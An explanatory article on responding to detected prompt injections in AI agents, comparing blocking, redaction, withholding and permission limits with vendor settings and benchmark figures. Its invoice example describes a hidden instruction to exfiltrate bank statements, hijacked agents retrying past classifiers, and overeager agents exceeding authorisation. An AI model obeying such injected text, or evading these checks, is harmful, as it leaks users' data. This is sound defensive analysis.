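# Responding to a detected prompt injection by blocking, redacting, quarantining, restricting or warning

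## The decision that follows a positive detection

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes a continuation. Developers turn one into an assistant by combining their own standing instructions, the user's request, and any documents the task calls for into a single input. A passage's position in that input does not indicate to the model whether the passage is an instruction or material to work on, as Liu explains in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026). A prompt injection is text written to exploit this and make the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's.

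A prompt injection is direct if the user types it to attack the developer's instructions. It is indirect if someone hides it in content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, in which case the user is the victim. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trace the systematic study of direct injection to Perez and Ribeiro in 2022 and of indirect injection to Greshake and colleagues in 2023.

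Indirect injection matters most for agents, which are language models that call tools, such as email or a shell, over several steps. After each call, software adds the tool's output to the model's input, called its context, and the model chooses the next step from everything in that context. Anyone who can write into a tool's output can therefore add text to the model's context. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) lists web pages, tool outputs, tool descriptions and the agent's stored memory as routes for outside content.

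Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm asks an AI agent to pay the invoices in the firm's inbox. The agent finds twenty messages, opens them, and calls a payment tool for each invoice. One invoice contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, to forward the last three months of bank statements to a certain address before paying. The bookkeeper wouldn't see this line on the page, but the software that extracts the text passes it to the model with the rest of the invoice. If the model follows the instruction, the agent sends the statements with the same email tool it uses for legitimate work, and the attacker doesn't have to break into anything.

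### What a detector returns

A detector is a classifier, rule set or model that scores content for prompt injection. In the invoice run, it would score each message from the email tool before the text enters the model's context.

Most detectors return a number or a grade, which the operator turns into a yes or no by setting a threshold. Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic for its customers, uses a scale from 1 to 99 on which a low number means a likely injection, according to its *Prompt injection detection*. Google's Model Armor grades content by likelihood instead, and the operator can choose to act on high likelihood only, on medium and above, or on low and above, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. A stricter threshold catches more injections but also flags more harmless text.

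Some detectors also return the position of the suspicious passage. A rule that searches for fixed wording identifies the characters that matched, so software can remove them. If a classifier gives one score to a whole email, that score can only guide action on the whole email.

A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Its miss rate, which many papers call the false negative rate, is the share of injections it fails to flag. Neither rate depends on how common injections are, as *Confidently Wrong* (2026) stresses, but the operator's risk does.

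Reducing a detector's false positives can also sharply reduce the share of injections it catches. Liu tested fifteen detectors on the tool outputs of simulated agents. On one set of tasks, PIGuard, an open classifier, flagged 29.5% of harmless outputs at its default threshold. When Liu adjusted the threshold so that PIGuard flagged only 1% of them, it caught 2.1% of the injections.

A detector's error rates are a poor measure of what happens to the user, so researchers measure the agent as well. They usually use the metrics from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang, Balunović and colleagues that simulates office, banking, travel and chat software. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, which in the invoice case means sending the statements to the attacker. Utility is the share of the user's tasks that the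 agent completes correctly, measured with and without an attack. *AgentDojo* counts a task under attack as solved only if the agent also avoids the attacker's side effects, so an agent that paid every invoice and forwarded the statements would fail. Researchers still report these metrics. *INFUSE* (2026), for example, compares the utility of 18 models with and without injections.

All of them are necessary. An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero.

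### How many flags are real

Suppose a detector catches 95% of injections and flags 0.5% of harmless items, and one item in 1,000 carries an injection. In a million items, the detector flags 950 of the 1,000 injections and 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless items, so about 16% of its flags are correct. If only one item in 10,000 carries an injection, the same detector flags 95 injections and about 5,000 harmless items, so about 2% of its flags are correct.

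In general, write *p* for the share of items that carry an injection, *c* for the share of injections caught and *f* for the false positive rate. The share of flags that are real, which statisticians call precision, is

*p·c* / (*p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*f*).

When injections are rare, the share of flags that are real depends almost entirely on the false positive rate, *f*. Catching 100% of injections instead of 95% would barely raise that share from 16%. At one injection in 1,000, *f* would have to be about 0.095%, a fifth of the rate assumed here, for half the flags to be real. At one in 10,000, it would have to be ten times lower still.

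The rarer attacks are, the smaller the share of a detector's flags that are real. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about systems that watch computer networks for break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate limits their usefulness and might have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. Shire and Kim give the same calculation for a modern classifier that does very well on conventional tests. With nine harmless prompts for every injection, 89% of its flags are real. That share falls to 43% at 99 to one and 7% at 999 to one.

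A similar result holds for detectors that audit an agent's finished sessions by examining its tool calls. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied one that scores a hijacked session higher than a clean one about 88% of the time. With 2% of sessions hijacked, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. In eleven published evaluations of such detectors, they found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, a mix that makes precision look far better than it would be in use.

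The least certain input to these calculations is *p*. Shire and Kim call a ratio of 999 to one realistic, while Abbasi and colleagues say only that successful hijacks are probably a small and unknown share of sessions. An operator can calculate the consequences of several values but will rarely know which one applies.

Still, the flag is informative, because it raises the chance that the item carries an injection about 160-fold, from 0.1% to 16%. Ignoring it would be a mistake, though it might also be wrong to treat it as proof.

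False alarms are more noticeable with agents because one task involves many items. If each harmless item has a 0.5% chance of being flagged, an agent that reads 100 of them has about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.995^100). For the bookkeeper's run of twenty messages, the chance is about 9.5%. If she runs the task every week, she gets about five false alarms a year. She would receive roughly one real injection a year if one in 1,000 messages contains one, or one a decade if the rate is one in 10,000.

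This treats false alarms as independent of each other, which they are not quite. Liu measured both quantities directly, replaying the correct tool calls for each task with no attack present:

| Detector and simulated setting | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2, *AgentDojo* | 30.1% | 69.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), *AgentDojo* | 0.6% | 2.1% |
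| ProtectAI v1, customer service | 5.1% | 6.8% |

The *AgentDojo* tasks involve about 3.5 tool outputs each. If false alarms were independent, the expected rates for the top two rows would be roughly 71% and 2%, close to what Liu found. In the customer-service setting, with about 2.3 outputs per task, the expected rate would be 11%, well above the measured 6.8%, because the false alarms there cluster in particular tasks. Clustering lowers the number of interrupted sessions, but someone whose work involves the kind of document that triggers false alarms may get one nearly every time.

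### The possible responses

Choosing how to respond to a flagged prompt injection is a separate decision from detecting it, with its own trade-offs. Security researchers made the same distinction for network alarms some time ago. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the observation that acting on every alarm is expensive while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and it focuses on designing the response policy.

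The table shows how the main responses would apply to the invoice with the hidden line. Who learns of the flag depends partly on the system's design, so that column gives the usual arrangement.

| Response | What it removes | Who learns of the flag | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording only | Nothing | The operator, from a log | Everything, with the hidden line in its context |
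| Blocking the request or ending the run | The whole task | The user, from an error message, and the operator | Nothing until someone starts a new run |
| Blocking a single action | One tool call, here the email with the statements | The operator; the model receives a refusal | Pay every invoice |
| Redaction | The flagged passage | The operator; the model may see a placeholder | Pay every invoice, including this one |
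| Withholding | The whole flagged invoice | Whoever has the power to release it | Pay the other invoices |
| Marking | Nothing | The model receives a warning label beside the text | Everything, including what the hidden line asks |
| Isolated reader | The raw text, in exchange for a narrow answer such as payee and amount | Possibly nobody | Pay every invoice from the extracted details |
| Restricting permissions | Tools, such as sending email, for the rest of the session | The operator; the user if a task then fails | Read, and use whatever tools remain |
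| Warning or asking | Nothing until the user answers | The user | Wait, then do what the user approves |

The isolated reader is a separate model without tools, so an injected instruction that takes control of it can't make it call any. "Quarantine" can mean either this arrangement or withholding a document. Restricting permissions addresses a different problem, the contaminated session. Once the agent has read flagged or untrusted content, all its later actions are suspect, even those that seem unrelated to the invoice.

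The responses differ most when the flag is false. Suppose the detector flags an ordinary invoice. If the system ends the run, twenty messages go unprocessed. If it withholds the document, one supplier waits for payment. If it marks the text, the agent probably pays every supplier. Liu assumes that the system either drops a flagged output or stops the task to ask a human, and so counts the task as lost whenever any harmless output is flagged. This fairly describes the simplest deployments, including *AgentDojo*'s detector defence, which aborts the agent on any flag and considerably reduced utility in the benchmark's 2024 tests. It is too pessimistic for a system with gentler options. The choice among them depends on how likely the flag is to be real, how much harm the injection could do and how disruptive the interruption would be.

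### What products offer

Commercial products offer fewer actions than the table lists. OpenRouter, a service that forwards developers' requests to many companies' models, checks each request against a list of patterns, such as known phrases for overriding instructions. OpenRouter's *Prompt Injection Detection* lists three actions the operator can choose from. "Flag" forwards the request unchanged and records the match. "Redact" replaces the matching words with a placeholder and forwards the rest. "Block" rejects the request before it reaches the model. If several of an operator's policies apply to one request, OpenRouter takes the most restrictive action.

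Cloudflare's documentation suggests choosing an action by score, blocking requests that score below 20 and challenging those that score below 40. A challenge is a check that the visitor must pass before continuing. The documentation also suggests combining the score with other signals, for example by blocking requests below 30 only when they seem to come from an automated program. A challenge suits direct injection, where the suspected attacker is sending the request. It would not help the bookkeeper, because it would not reach the person who wrote the white text.

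Security products often mention redaction but less often apply it to injections. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a filter called Bedrock Guardrails that can block, mask or detect content, but AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* limits masking to sensitive information such as names and email addresses. For prompt attacks, AWS offers only blocking or detection without action. The security company CrowdStrike has a similar division. In its *Prompt Rules*, the detector for malicious prompts can report or block, while the detectors for personal data can also rewrite the text. A likely reason, given above, is that an injection often lacks the clear start and end of a phone number. OpenRouter can offer redaction because its patterns match specific strings.

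CrowdStrike also lets administrators choose what users see when its browser extension blocks something, including a custom message or no message at all. Blocking and notifying the user are therefore separate settings, even within one product.

None of these menus includes an isolated reader or a cut in the agent's permissions. Products of this kind inspect text on its way to or from a model and usually have no control over which tools the agent holds, so whoever builds the agent must supply those responses. In June 2026, AWS moved some way towards this division of labour by announcing an interface that only detects. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, a developer can call it before the model sees a prompt, before the agent runs a tool or after a tool returns a result, and gets back a score between 0 and 1. The developer's own code then blocks the content,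 lets it through, retries or sends the matter to a person.

### Why operators begin by recording

Each of these vendors has a mode that records flags without acting on them. OpenRouter calls it "flag", Cloudflare calls it "log", CrowdStrike calls it "Report Only Mode", and Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* calls it "Inspect only". AWS added a detect mode to Guardrails in April 2025, and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) presents it as a way to preview what a policy would do before deploying it.

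Cloudflare's advice is typical. The operator first logs all prompts that score below a moderate threshold, say 40, and reads them. The operator then lowers the threshold if the rule caught legitimate prompts or raises it if attacks got through, and starts blocking only after this tuning.

The reason to do this is that a detector's false positive rate on one kind of text is a poor guide to its rate on another. Liu found that ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of *AgentDojo*'s tool outputs and 66.9% of the customer-service records. Those outputs contained no instructions. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a confirmation that a password had been updated. Similarly, Shire and Kim found that a classifier that flagged about 1% of harmless items in its ordinary test set flagged 31% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. The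 bookkeeper's operator can't look up the rate for invoices and has to measure it on invoices.

UT Austin's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* note that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore a system, so a team that switches on blocking too early may end up with no detector.

The product pages don't specify how much to record, and measuring a low false positive rate takes more items than one might guess. *PVDetector* (2026), which proposes a detector for single-purpose agents, sets thresholds on 100 harmless queries, aiming for at most 1% false positives. This is common practice in research, but a detector with a true false positive rate of 2% would still flag at most one of 100 harmless items about 40% of the time. Distinguishing a rate of 0.5% from 2% with any confidence takes about a thousand items, and measuring a rate of 0.1% takes several thousand.

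Recording has two drawbacks. First, any injection that arrives during the trial reaches the model as if there were no detector. Second, the log contains the items that raised a flag, so reading it gives a good idea of the false alarms but almost none of the misses. To follow Cloudflare's instruction to raise the threshold if attacks get through, the operator needs some other way of noticing them, such as planting test injections in the traffic.

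### What no response can reach

A response begins only when the detector flags an input, so an injection it misses triggers no response in any row of the table.

The effect on security is easy to write down. Let *a* be the attack success rate with no defence, and *r* the success rate that remains after the system responds to a flagged injection. If the detector catches a share *c* of injections, the overall attack success rate is

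(1 − *c*)·*a* + *c*·*r*.

The choice of response changes only *r*. Suppose the detector catches 69.4% of injections, the rate Liu measured for Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on *AgentDojo* at a 1% false positive rate, and the undefended agent follows half of all injections. Even a perfect response (*r* = 0) leaves an attack success rate of about 15%. The formula holds only if the injections the detector misses work as well as the ones it catches. Some injections disguised to evade the detector may also be harder for the model to follow, which would lower the figure.

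Liu's best detector caught 82.2% of the *AgentDojo* injections and all of those in the customer-service setting, but only 37.7% on a third benchmark made of emails, tables and code. PIGuard showed the opposite pattern, catching 95.1% on the third benchmark, but it had been trained partly on material from that benchmark. Liu used fixed, published attacks and warns that an attacker who adapted to a particular detector would lower all these rates. An attacker who only wants an invoice run to fail can instead plant text that triggers a flag.

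In the invoice case, the detector misses the injection because it gives the message 0.41 against a threshold of 0.5. The hidden line enters the context without a label, the email tool is still available, and nobody asks the bookkeeper anything. She may even be worse off than with no detector if she has come to take a lack of warnings as a sign that the inbox is safe.

Some of the responses in the table can be applied without waiting for a flag. An operator can send every incoming email through an isolated reader, or prevent every session that reads the inbox from sending email. The detector's miss rate then doesn't affect those measures, but the inconvenience extends to every session, not just the flagged ones. Liu recommends combining the two approaches, using the detector as a filter in front of defences that keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that plans actions.

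## Refusing the request, ending the run or denying one action

Nearly every product offers blocking as a response to prompt injection, but blocking can mean three things. The software can refuse a user's message before the model receives it, end an agent's run when a detector flags a tool output, or deny one action the agent proposes and let it continue the task. These differ in how much useful work a false alarm wastes.

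### The same inbox under each block

The software can refuse a message by scoring what the user types and returning an error if the score crosses a threshold. This helps against direct injection, for example if a temporary worker at the firm types an instruction to ignore the payment limits that the developer set. It doesn't catch an instruction hidden in an invoice, because the bookkeeper types only "pay the invoices in the inbox", which is harmless, and the software reads the invoice after the check.

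In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, the check on user input runs alongside the model by default, to save time. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the model may already have run tools by the time the check flags the input, so a developer who wants to refuse a request before the model acts has to turn the parallel mode off. The developer also has to keep the refused message out of the conversation history, or the software will send it to the model again on every later turn, according to OpenAI's *Quickstart*. In a chain of several agents, the check covers only the first, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*.

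To end a run, the software scores each tool output and stops calling the model as soon as one is flagged. Suppose the agent pays each invoice as it opens it, and the hidden line is in the thirteenth of twenty messages. The run ends with twelve messages dealt with and eight not, and the bookkeeper has to work out which suppliers were paid. Restarting doesn't help much until somebody removes the thirteenth message or overrides the flag, because the detector will probably flag it again.

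To deny an action, the software checks each tool call the agent proposes before running it. If the agent tries to email the bank statements to a strange address, the software doesn't send the email and returns a refusal to the model, which can continue paying invoices. A flag on the thirteenth message wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't identify which later action to stop. Systems that deny actions therefore usually use a different kind of check, which compares the action with what the user asked for.

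### Who bears the cost of a block

The best argument for refusing messages and ending runs is that the model never acts on the flagged text, so *r*, the attack success rate after a flag, is zero. The rule also doesn't require a model to read the text and judge whether it is dangerous, a judgement the text may be written to influence. An auditor can test the rule by sending in a flagged item and confirming that nothing happens afterwards.

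With direct injection, a refusal also affects the right person, the one who sent the message. An attacker has no claim to an answer, and a legitimate user whose message triggers the detector is there to rephrase it.

With indirect injection, the person refused is the victim. The bookkeeper and the nineteen other people who wrote to her did nothing wrong, while the attacker has lost nothing and can send another invoice. At the rates assumed earlier, ending the run would stop about five of her payment runs a year because of false alarms and one because of a real attack.

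Blocking may still be worthwhile where money is involved, because a bank transfer to a thief is hard to reverse and most suppliers can wait a day to be paid. It is harder to justify for an agent that summarises news articles.

### What ending the run cost in a benchmark

Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) measured this drawback in *CommandSans*. They compared their own method, which deletes suspicious instructions from tool outputs, with a baseline that runs the detector Sentinel (Ivry and Nahum, 2025) on tool outputs and blocks the agent if it finds an injection. They tested the baseline on *AgentDojo*'s 97 ordinary tasks and on 629 attacked cases, in which a tool output contains a message that poses as the user and asks for something else to be done first. They also used Agent Security Bench, which covers ten fields such as finance and online shopping.

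Each cell gives the figure without a defence, then the figure with blocking.

| Benchmark and model | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentDojo*, GPT-4o | 69.07% → 7.22% | 46.89% → 7.80% | 34.67% → 0% |
| *AgentDojo*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 88.66% → 8.25% | 82.09% → 7.59% | 4.95% → 0% |
| *AgentDojo*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.38% → 9.28% | 64.59% → 7.59% | 16.02% → 0% |
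| Agent Security Bench, GPT-4o | 73.00% → 61.75% | 69.25% → 0% | 70.25% → 25.25% |
| Agent Security Bench, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 93.00% → 90.00% | 94.00% → 0% | 34.25% → 13.50% |

On *AgentDojo*, blocking stopped every attack but reduced the number of ordinary tasks GPT-4o completed from 67 of 97 to 7. Claude Sonnet 3.7 already resisted about 95% of the attacks without blocking, yet blocking reduced the number of tasks it completed by 78, compared with 60 for GPT-4o.

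Losses this large could come from a detector that raises too many false alarms or from a response that discards the whole task each time. The *AgentDojo* figures without an attack help to separate these causes, because every flag there is false. If false alarms end a share *q* of runs, and hit easy and hard tasks alike, utility falls from *u* to *u*·(1 − *q*). This makes *q* about 90% for GPT-4o and about 91% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. At roughly 3.5 tool outputs per task, Sentinel would have to flag nearly half of all harmless outputs to end that many runs, a higher rate than the 30.1% that Liu measured for ProtectAI v2.

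A detector with fewer false alarms would preserve much more utility. Prompt Guard 2 raised a false alarm in 2.1% of *AgentDojo* tasks in Liu's test. If the software had ended the run each time, GPT-4o's utility without an attack would have fallen from 69.07% to about 67.6%. So nearly all of the loss in the first column for *AgentDojo* comes from Sentinel's false alarms on that kind of text.

The results on Agent Security Bench point the same way. Without an attack, Sentinel lowered utility by about 11 percentage points for GPT-4o and only 3 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. When Das and colleagues added injections, utility fell to zero for both models, although the undefended models completed 69.25% and 94% of the same tasks. The response causes this loss, because when every flag ends the run, the user loses the task whether the flag is correct or false. A better detector can't fix this, since even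 a perfect one would end every attacked run.

On that benchmark, a quarter of the attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded, yet the agent completed none of the users' tasks. If Sentinel had missed those injections entirely, the agent should have completed some of the tasks too. Sentinel may have flagged something only after the agent had done what the attacker wanted, in which case ending the run lost the user's task without preventing the harm.

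A detector that stops nine in ten ordinary runs will also stop most attacks, and the zeros on *AgentDojo* don't carry over to other text. On BIPIA, a benchmark that hides instructions in emails, tables, code and news, the same detector cut attack success on emails from 68.5% to 6.5% but didn't reduce it on news summaries (61.5% without the detector, 63% with it).

Das and colleagues, who work at ETH Zurich and the security company Snyk, were proposing an alternative to blocking. They tested one detector as their blocking baseline and did not pair it with a gentler response. The 7% is best read as the result of letting a badly matched detector end runs. False positive rates vary so much with the kind of text that this is a real risk, but it isn't the usual result of blocking.

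### Deny and continue in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It used to ask for permission before most of these actions, and users approved 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes replacing these requests with a second model, the classifier, which approves or denies actions in the user's place.

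Some actions skip the classifier, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. For the rest, the software gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' outputs or the agent's explanations. Injected text in those outputs never reaches the classifier, so the classifier can't detect it but also can't be misled by it directly. In the invoice run, the classifier would receive the request to pay the invoices and a proposed email that sends three months of bank statements to an outside address, and that mismatch is enough for a denial. A separate detector scans the tool outputs, but it only adds a warning to the agent's context.

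This design can miss an injection that changes a detail of an action the user requested. Suppose the hidden line gives a new account number for the payment instead of asking for bank statements. The agent then proposes to pay an invoice, as the bookkeeper asked. Anthropic accepts a version of this problem. If the user never named a particular item, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found its identifier in a genuine lookup or made it up.

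The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no to each action and leans towards blocking. Only if the filter flags the action does the model look again, this time reasoning at length before it decides. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions flagged (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
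|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for instance by deleting remote branches when asked to tidy up. The 17% is the miss rate for these actions, not for prompt injections. The synthetic data theft is closer to what an injection would ask for. The 17% also rests on about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

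When the classifier denies an action, the software doesn't run it. The agent receives the denial as the result of its tool call, with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. This is why Anthropic calls false positives "survivable". If each one ended the session, even a false positive rate of 0.4% per action would end about a third of sessions with 100 reviewed actions. Under deny and continue, the agent usually has to retry only once after a false positive. Anthropic reports that the agent "usually finds an alternative path" but gives no figure.

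Retries help an attacker too. An injection that has taken control of the agent can make it propose one harmful action after another until the classifier misses one. If each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 16% of the time in three attempts and about 69% in twenty. These figures are probably too high, because the classifier will tend to deny the same trick each time, but the number of denials still needs a limit. In the original design, the software stopped the agent after 3 consecutive denials or 20 in total and brought in the human. If the agent was running unattended, the software ended the process.

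Those limits still hold, and users can't change them, according to Anthropic's current documentation. In an interactive session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user when it reaches either limit, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. When an unattended run reaches a limit, Claude Code still refuses the action but no longer ends the run. This lets an overnight job continue after a cluster of false alarms, which the documentation attributes mostly to the classifier lacking information about the user's systems. However, it also lets a hijacked agent in an unattended run keep trying after its twentieth denial.

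### Evidence that denying actions works

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports newer tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response. In a separate study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands planted in test sessions. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a denial, but that figure doesn't separate justified denials from false alarms.

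Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the classifier, because the latest Claude models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09% even with permission checks turned off, which left auto mode almost nothing to prevent. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative about reviewing actions in general. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time in OpenAI's own Auto-review mode. Reviewing actions appears to have removed about two thirds of the successful attacks, though Anthropic, a competitor, paid for the test, and OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer soon afterwards.

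*ToolSafe* (2026) contrasts its approach with LlamaFirewall, an earlier system that ends the task when it detects unsafe behaviour. In *ToolSafe*, a guard model checks each proposed tool call and returns feedback that the agent uses to choose its next step. The paper reports that this feedback corrects tasks that injections had diverted. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) lets the agent choose, after a flag, between calling no tool and proposing a revised call, which the guard then checks again. The second check is essential because the injection may have taken over the agent making the choice.

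### OpenAI's tripwire

OpenAI's Guardrails library lets developers add automatic checks to software that uses language models. When a check finds a violation, it triggers a "tripwire", which by default raises an error that blocks execution. OpenAI's *Tripwires* explains that developers can also suppress the error and write a different response.

The library's check for prompt injection uses a language model to compare each proposed tool call with the user's goal before the tool runs, then to compare the tool's output with the same goal afterwards. OpenAI's page on the check gives the example of a user who asks about the weather in Tokyo. If the agent tries to wire money, the check flags the call. If the weather tool returns the user's bank balance along with the temperature, the check flags the output. In the invoice run, the check should flag the tool call that attempts to email the statements.

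How much the flag stops depends on which version of the library the developer uses. In the version that wraps ordinary model requests, the tripwire raises the error and the request fails. The version for agents by default rejects only the offending call or output, and the agent can continue and explain the problem to the user. A single setting makes any violation halt the run instead. Developers who switch versions without checking the default may therefore block more or less than they intended.

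In an early test by OpenAI, the default model caught 98.6% of violations at a 1% false positive rate. The test used 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of them containing a violation. A later version of OpenAI's page uses attacked sessions from *AgentDojo* and reports that the same model caught 0% at the same false positive rate. That test included only 97 harmless samples, so a 1% false positive rate allows no false alarms, and one harmless sample with a top score is enough to produce the 0%. The page's other figures imply that the check could catch at least 95% of violations with one or two false alarms. That is a false positive rate of 1% to 2%, but 97 samples are too few to be sure of it.

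The check also takes a median of about 1.5 seconds with the default model, and it runs twice for each tool call. If the bookkeeper's agent makes 40 calls one after another, the checks add about two minutes.

A block also depends on the check running. By default, if a check in OpenAI's library fails to run, for example because the developer has misspelt a model's name, the software continues as if the check had found nothing. Developers can switch to a stricter mode that raises an error instead. When Anthropic's servers review a Claude Code action and return no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. In the JavaScript version of OpenAI's agent toolkit, checks on tools apply to functions the developer has defined, but not to the built-in tools for running shell commands, controlling a computer and editing files.

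Rejecting a tool output is much more drastic than rejecting a tool call, because the software replaces the entire output with a rejection message and the agent loses everything else in it. If the bookkeeper's email tool returns all twenty messages at once, rejecting the output because of the hidden line in one message also removes the other nineteen.

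## Removing the flagged document or passage

If one of twenty messages containing invoices is flagged, software that knows which one can remove it and pass on the other nineteen. Withholding keeps the whole flagged document out of the model's context, either permanently or until someone releases it. Redaction deletes only the flagged passage or replaces it with a placeholder, so the agent can still pay all twenty invoices, but the software has to find where the injection begins and ends.

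### What to tell the user

Silently removing a document can make an answer wrong. Suppose the bookkeeper asks how much the firm owes its suppliers, and the software has withheld one of the twenty invoices, for £4,200. The agent adds up the other nineteen and reports a total that is £4,200 too low, and nothing in its answer looks unusual. An error message would have annoyed her more, but she wouldn't have relied on a wrong total.

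A withheld document needs a notice that gives its sender and subject, the reason for holding it, and a way to release it. If the software discards the document instead of holding it, the notice has to identify it well enough for the user to find the original in their inbox. The software should write this notice itself, because an agent that never received the document can't mention it.

Releasing a document is also risky. If the bookkeeper clicks "release", the whole text enters the context, including the white line of text she can't see on the page. The notice should show her the extracted text, including that line. If the flag is correct, she would do better to pay that invoice by hand.

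Redaction interrupts her less, but the software may cut something that matters. If the deleted sentence offered a discount for paying within a week, the agent pays too much. She needs to know which invoice the software edited and what it removed. A placeholder also helps the agent by marking a gap it can report. Without one, the edited text looks complete.

### Withholding whole documents

Withholding needs only a yes or no for each document, so it works with any detector. Long documents are harder to check because an injected sentence makes up a tiny part of the text. In *PISanitizer*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran three detectors on research papers, government reports, news articles, code and other long texts. DataSentinel and AttentionTracker flagged every document, whether or not it contained an injection. Meta's PromptGuard flagged no clean documents but missed between 50% and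 99% of the injected ones, depending on the kind of text. The bookkeeper's agent would therefore receive no long contracts if the operator used DataSentinel, and would receive most of the injected ones if the operator used PromptGuard. An operator can split a long document into pieces and score each one, but every piece adds another chance of a false alarm.

*SearchInject* measured how well a filter withheld planted pages from an agent's web search results. Of the planted pages, 104 reached the top five results and 21 remained after filtering, a reduction of about 80%. However, the study didn't confirm any case in which an undefended agent followed a planted page, so it shows that the filter kept most of these pages from the agent, but not that it reduced attack success.

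### Tagging every instruction to an AI

CommandSans, which Das and colleagues compared with ending the run, places a small model between the tools and the agent. The model marks each token (a word or part of a word) in a tool's output that belongs to an instruction to an AI. The software deletes the marked tokens and passes the rest to the agent.

To train the model, Das and colleagues took 4,000 harmless examples from two public collections of tasks for AI assistants and had GPT-4 mark every instruction addressed to an AI. They checked 100 examples from each labelling run by hand and found fewer than 5% mislabelled. Instructions to people stay in the text. In one training example, an email asks its human recipient to post an application and make a payment, and a note lower down, the only part labelled, tells the email assistant to send summaries of bank statements to a stranger. A variant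 called CommandSans* also learned from about 5,000 synthetic tool outputs that contained injections, and from text with random characters and HTML tags inserted.

Tagging instructions may be easier than judging malice, because judging malice requires facts outside the text. "Send the statements to this address" is an attack in a supplier's invoice but a normal request in an email from the firm's accountant. Whether a sentence addresses an AI is usually clear from the sentence itself. Training data is also easier to find, since there are large public collections of instructions to AI systems but few realistic injections. Mistakes also do little harm as long as harmless documents rarely contain instructions to an AI. Some do, such as files that tell a programming agent how to build and test a project.

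Das and colleagues tested the idea by training a comparable model to label injections instead of instructions. On *AgentDojo* with GPT-4o, this model reduced the attack success rate from 34.67% to 21.92%, while CommandSans* reduced it to 3.48%. CommandSans* also had the 4,000 harmless examples, so the difference may not come from the labels alone. Another of their experiments isolated the effect of the labels more closely by using the same model design and nearly the same synthetic text. They measured F1, which combines the share of tagged tokens that are correct with the share of instruction tokens found. On text from *AgentDojo*, instruction labels gave an F1 of 0.945 and injection labels 0.647. On text from Agent Security Bench, the scores were 0.683 and 0.689. Instruction labels therefore had a large advantage on *AgentDojo* but none on Agent Security Bench, even though the models were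 scored against instruction labels, which should favour CommandSans.

The main results on *AgentDojo* give each figure without a defence, then with CommandSans*:

| Model | Attack success rate | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.67% → 3.48% | 69.07% → 77.32% | 46.89% → 63.75% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 4.95% → 0.74% | 88.66% → 84.54% | 82.09% → 79.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.02% → 0.84% | 79.38% → 74.23% | 64.59% → 59.01% |

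Without an attack, GPT-4o completed eight more of the 97 tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 four fewer and Gemini 2.5 Pro five fewer. Differences of this size could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss of more than five points under attack is harder to dismiss as chance because it was measured over hundreds of cases.

Training on injected examples did not always help. On BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables, code and news, the plain version of CommandSans reduced attack success from 57.1% to 13.8%, while CommandSans*, the version trained on injected examples, reduced it only to 26.5%. On tables, attack success was 11% with the plain version and 45% with CommandSans*.

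### People trying to get past CommandSans

Das and colleagues also asked expert attackers to break CommandSans. The target was an email agent that could read, search and send messages. An attacker placed one email in the inbox, and the agent then received a fixed request to summarise the emails about the bank UBS. The attacker won if the agent sent the summaries to one outside address or a prepared message to another. Attackers knew the agent's design and source code, but not the tagging model's weights. They could switch the defence off to test an idea, and after each attempt they saw which words CommandSans had deleted.

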